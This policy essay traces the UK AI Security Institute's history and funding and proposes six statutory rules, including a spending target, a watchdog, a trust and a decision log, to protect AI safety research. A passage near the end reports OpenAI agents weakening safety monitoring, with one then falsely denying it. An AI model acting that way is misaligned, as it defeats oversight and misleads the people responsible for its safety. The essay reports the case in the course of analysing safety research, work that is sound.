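The Institute began as a government taskforce in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026). That year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes him recalling that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

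Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the Institute. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that a press release from DSIT (2025), then the science department, called a "reset". Ten days later the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament about the change in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), which stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the June 2025 spending review gave the Institute £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year. The Institute itself puts its funding at £66 million a year and says it has more than 100 technical staff.

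Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. AI was not a priority for him, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. That month he abolished DSIT, which had lasted little more than three years (Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) complains of the wasted time). The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been placed elsewhere, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The Institute ended up with more money than before, because HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October.

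Three prime ministers from two parties have backed the Institute, giving it much steadier support than its American counterpart has had. But no Act of Parliament created it. When members of both Houses asked in 2025 whether it would get statutory powers or binding regulatory functions, ministers answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. Parallel Parliament records the answers from July (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) and October.

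The Institute therefore depends on companies' goodwill to see new models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute.

### Testing money and foundational money

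The Institute is known mostly for testing new models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It funds foundational research mainly through the Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of funders. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers anywhere in the world. Its priorities included information theory, cryptography and computational complexity, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, pays for more immediate work, such as preventing misuse.

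If the Alignment Project spends its £15 million over two years, that is £7.5 million a year, about 11% of the Institute's £66 million. Other funders supplied some of the £15 million. The Institute's own staff also do some foundational work, but nobody outside can tell how much. In its announcement, HM Treasury assigned the extra £120 million to "testing and research" without dividing it between the two or saying which years it covers.

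The same thing happened in November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes £500 million of new Budget money for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The list does not include foundational research, so a rule that protects only total funding would let testing crowd it out.

### Six rules

The design keeps the Institute and adds six rules, which could sit in one Act.

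1. Britain must aim to spend £200 million a year on AI safety research, at 2026 prices. A fixed sum leaves officials no denominator to argue about.
2. Public spending must reach £525 million in the first three years and £600 million in each three-year period after that, with at least a quarter for foundational research. The lower start gives universities time to hire.
3. A watchdog with a staff of 15, which Parliament appoints and funds, must compare planned spending with the target before each budget vote, and the minister must reply before the vote. The Institute cannot do this itself, because it spends much of the money.
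4. An independent trust must receive £278 million at the start and pay out £25 million a year for foundational research for 15 years. Ministers cannot cut money that has already left the government.
5. No public body may buy AI services from a large developer that does not publish, every quarter, the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. Britain cannot easily fine a company in California, but it can stop being a customer.
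6. The responsible minister must sign a log entry for every programme that he or she starts, cancels or substantially changes, and a panel must review the entry three years later. An inquiry can then see what the minister knew.

The £200 million a year comes from the one-third benchmark. The government allocated £2 billion for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, which is £500 million a year, and a third of that is £167 million. Adding the October package of roughly £600 million, spread over three years, raises the base to about £700 million a year and the third to about £233 million. The £200 million is in the middle of that range. It is also less than 1% of the annual public research budget, which Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* puts at £86 billion in total between 2026 and 2030.

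Britain probably spends a little over half of this now. If the £120 million covers three years, the Institute will have about £100 million a year. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme adds perhaps £15 million until it ends in late 2027, and university grants add an unknown amount. The first three years would therefore look like this:

| Year | Total | Testing and other safety research | Foundational, from the trust | Foundational, from the yearly budget |
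|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £150m | £112.5m | £25m | £12.5m |
| 2 | £175m | £131.25m | £25m | £18.75m |
| 3 | £200m | £150m | £25m | £25m |

By the earlier endowment calculation, the trust's £278 million would cover a quarter of the annual payment for 15 years at a 4% return. Only the trust's yearly payments should count towards the target. If the initial transfer counted, a minister could meet more than half of the first period's target in one day and then stop.

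The law should also require the prime minister to name one minister who answers for the total, and to name another within 14 days of any reorganisation. Since July the Cabinet Office has run the Institute, while the renamed business department is responsible for science, so each could blame the other for a shortfall. Burnham has said he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which would be an obvious place to name the minister.

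The watchdog's deadlines need to be in law too. In July 2026 a committee of MPs asked to meet the Institute, and the request went unconfirmed until September, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026). The delay may have been innocent, since the government was moving the Institute between departments and Parliament was on its summer break. But if the watchdog waited that long for figures each autumn, it would miss the budget vote.

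The same Act should establish the Institute, since Lewis found that agencies created by statute last longer. The Act would also be the natural place for a power to see models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of that power and of independent checks on companies' safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

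Company disclosure matters more than its place in the list suggests. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, Reuters noted in its coverage of the October package, and Britain's whole £200 million is about 2% of that. The purchasing rule gives Britain only limited influence, because government departments increasingly depend on a few companies' models and ministers would be reluctant to give them up. Ministers should be able to grant an exemption, but only with a signed entry in the log.

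The log could start with the £120 million, recording how much the minister gave to testing and to foundational research, and what the Institute's scientists had advised. People are already changing roles. Jade Leung, who helped establish the Institute, stepped back from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains its vice-chair.

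The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham asked the Institute to publish a letter it had sent him. The letter warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Because this warning is on the public record, a minister who cuts foundational research after that date cannot later say that nobody had warned the government.

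### A new government halves the budget in year three

Suppose a new government takes office in year 2 and wants to halve safety spending in year 3. The trust already has its money, so the cut applies to the other £175 million and reduces it to £87.5 million. With the trust's £25 million, total spending would be £112.5 million instead of £200 million.

The watchdog would publish the £87.5 million gap before the budget vote. If the government went ahead anyway, a court could declare that it had broken the law.

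A government with a majority would avoid the court by passing a short Act to suspend the target for three years, and the design cannot prevent that.

The trust makes the larger difference to researchers. Without it, ministers could cancel all £50 million of foundational research and keep only the testing they need for the next model, whereas the trust would keep at least £25 million a year going. Existing contracts would protect some of the other £25 million, which comes from the yearly budget. If that budget pays for four-year grants, £18.75 million of it in year 3 is already promised to projects that began in the first two years. Halving it to £12.5 million would force the funder to break agreements with universities.

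So the design can't stop a determined government from cutting foundational research, but it limits the loss to half the research's funding. The example also assumes that the government funded the trust in full at the start, rather than in instalments that a successor could cancel.

### Officials relabel other work as safety research

A ministry that is £50 million short might be tempted to close the gap by counting the new cyber defence schemes, the AI Biosecurity Lab, or even the model credits worth up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab. At face value, those credits would meet a whole year's target without any public money, and they would come from the companies whose models the Institute tests.

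Parliament fixes the list of qualifying research before each period, and the list excludes all three. It could reasonably start from the 13 topics of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, leaving out the chapter on society's resilience, which covers much of the cyber and biological work. Gifts in kind should never count toward the commitment.

Relabelling is harder to catch when the work qualifies. UKRI has £38.6 billion for the four years to 2030. Officials might find £20 million a year of existing mathematics and computer science grants on the theory of learning and count them towards the commitment. They would not have to say anything false, but Britain would have no more research than before.

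A recounting rule would remove the gain. Whenever officials start counting a type of grant, they would also have to calculate how much was spent on it the previous year and raise the target by that amount. Counting £20 million of old grants would then raise the year's target from £200 million to £220 million and leave the gap unchanged.

The quarter reserved for foundational research needs its own criterion, because the Institute could describe its model tests as a new science of measurement, and sometimes that description would be accurate. The watchdog could ask whether the team would drop the work if no company released a new model that year. If so, the work is testing. At an average of £500,000 a grant, £50 million pays for about 100 grants a year, few enough for the watchdog's staff to read every one, though they would still disagree with the Institute about some.

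### The research agenda becomes obsolete

ARIA's cancelled competition shows how quickly this can happen. The list should therefore name problems, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, rather than methods, such as a particular way of proving that a system is safe. A funder could then abandon a failing method overnight, spend the money on another approach to the same problem, and explain why in the log.

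Some new research will not fit any listed problem. The law could allow up to 10% of each year's total (£20 million in year 3) to go to unlisted work if two outside reviewers agree that it is AI safety research. This reserve should stay small because it would be the easiest place to hide relabelled projects.

The trust carries the greatest risk of funding work that no longer matters, because its money is committed for 15 years. If its whole purpose became pointless after five years, it would still hold about £203 million. A broad purpose makes that less likely. The trustees should also have to publish a review every five years by outside reviewers who hold none of its grants. If the review concluded that the work was no longer useful, Parliament could pass an Act to recover the balance, but a minister acting alone could not recover it.

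### What if the harm comes within two years?

All of this takes time, and there may not be much. Leung told The Star that she loses sleep over how much faster the technology moves than the governments that have to respond to it.

Forecasters disagree widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. The update's authors all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

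The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

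The two forecasts concern different events. An AI that can do AI research might still be worse than a good lawyer, so some of the 20-year gap would remain even if everyone agreed about the technology. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn developments that led the AI Futures Project to change its mind. The panel's dates now look too late, but that does not mean 2027 is right.

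British experience suggests that if ministers introduced a bill in early 2027, a working watchdog would be in place around the start of 2029. The Institute went from taskforce to launch in seven months, but it needed no legislation. ARIA's bill took almost a year to get through Parliament, and the agency took another 11 months to open.

| Part of the design | Needs an Act? | Earliest start | In use before the end of 2027 |
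|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | No | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Published division of the £120m | No | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Audit of safety spending by the National Audit Office | No | Spring 2027 | About 9 months |
| New round of foundational grants | No | Summer 2027 | About 6 months |
| Purchasing rule for AI companies | Probably not | Autumn 2027 | About 3 months |
| Trust | Probably | 2028 | None |
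| Target and watchdog | Yes | Early 2029 | None |

If the panel's dates are right, the watchdog would publish at least 18 annual reports before AI reached the milestone, and a doctoral student who started in 2027 would have 15 years of research behind them. In that case, the slow parts of the design would be the valuable ones. If the AI Futures Project is right, the target and the watchdog would arrive after the milestone they were meant to prepare for, and the same student would still be in the first year of a doctorate when AI reached it.

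A short lag solves part of the accountability problem. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so if serious harm appeared in 2028, many of the ministers who set the 2026 Budget would probably still be in office. MPs could question them as usual, and voters could remove them. Eight-year pay deferrals and backwards pensions would be irrelevant. The log would still matter, because ministers would dispute what officials had told them.

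In 2027, ministers should therefore start the five parts that probably need no Act, without waiting for the bill. These parts cost little except for the grants, which should go first to experienced researchers who can change subject quickly. The bill is also worth introducing, because a watchdog costing £1.5 million a year would be a cheap precaution even if the bill had only a one-in-three chance of taking effect in time. The trust is a more expensive bet, at £278 million, and most of that money would sit unspent through the years that the AI Futures Project thinks most dangerous. Its rules should let the trustees bring forward up to three years of payments, or £75 million, when they judge the research urgent.

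A bleaker version of the short-lag argument draws on *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superhuman AI to cause human extinction. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of dedicated research to be confident that such systems are safe. If they are right about that, and the AI Futures Project is right about the dates, no research budget could close the deficit in time. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt AI development worldwide.

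A spending law would not halt AI development. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the British government declined to support a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, although it was exploring narrower measures. The design would still help those who favour a halt, because the log and the disclosures would show legislators how far safety research had fallen behind, which is the evidence they would need to justify one.

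### What if AI does the research later, and cheaply?

A finance minister might reasonably ask why Britain should pay people to do research in 2027 that AI could do for a fraction of the price in 2029. That question has become much harder to dismiss. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Infobae, Anthropic also said in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

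Costs are falling too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If safety research followed that trend, a project that costs £1 million today would cost about £77,000 next year. Waiting would be the obvious choice, at least for work that nobody needs sooner.

This argument works for some foundational research. A simple program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so people can accept a proof they could not have found themselves. Parts of the Alignment Project's agenda, such as complexity theory, could benefit in the same way. A funder would waste money by paying ten people for four years to prove something a machine will prove in a week.

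Most safety questions do not have that form. No formal statement captures the claim that a model will not deceive its supervisors, so a proof checker cannot verify it. Somebody has to judge whether the experiment tested the right thing, and the AI system that ran the experiment is a poor judge. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. A company that relied on such an agent's account of its own safety research could be misled.

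Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 safety results a year and 100 of them are wrong. An AI reviewer built from the same model as those systems shares many of their blind spots and catches only 30 of the errors, while independent people with good tools catch 80. If each check takes a week, Britain needs about 22 full-time checkers. They must understand the subject well enough to overrule the AI, and universities take years to train such people. If the number of results then rises 13-fold, Britain would need almost 300 checkers and could not find that many.

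Checking therefore also has to take less effort, and finding out how to achieve that is itself safety research. This research includes methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and tests that use planted faults to measure how often reviewers miss them. It should not wait for automation, because people will need it to trust the automated results. The design should fund it first from the £50 million for foundational research.

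Barnett and Scher ask which research should be ready to hand to AI systems once those systems can automate safety work. The Institute could prepare now by keeping a public list of such research questions, each with a test that would show whether an answer was right. The list would resemble the "hibernated" studies that the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted for the next pandemic, and a few staff could maintain it.

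Automation would also change what the money buys. The Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and if AI systems do most of the research, that access may matter more than salaries. The annual plan would then have to report computing power and the number of people who check results, because the number of researchers could fall in a year when the field produced more than ever.

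The law should still let a minister delay any spending above the target. The log entry for that decision would have to state what share of safety research the minister expects AI systems to be doing, by what date, and who will check their work.
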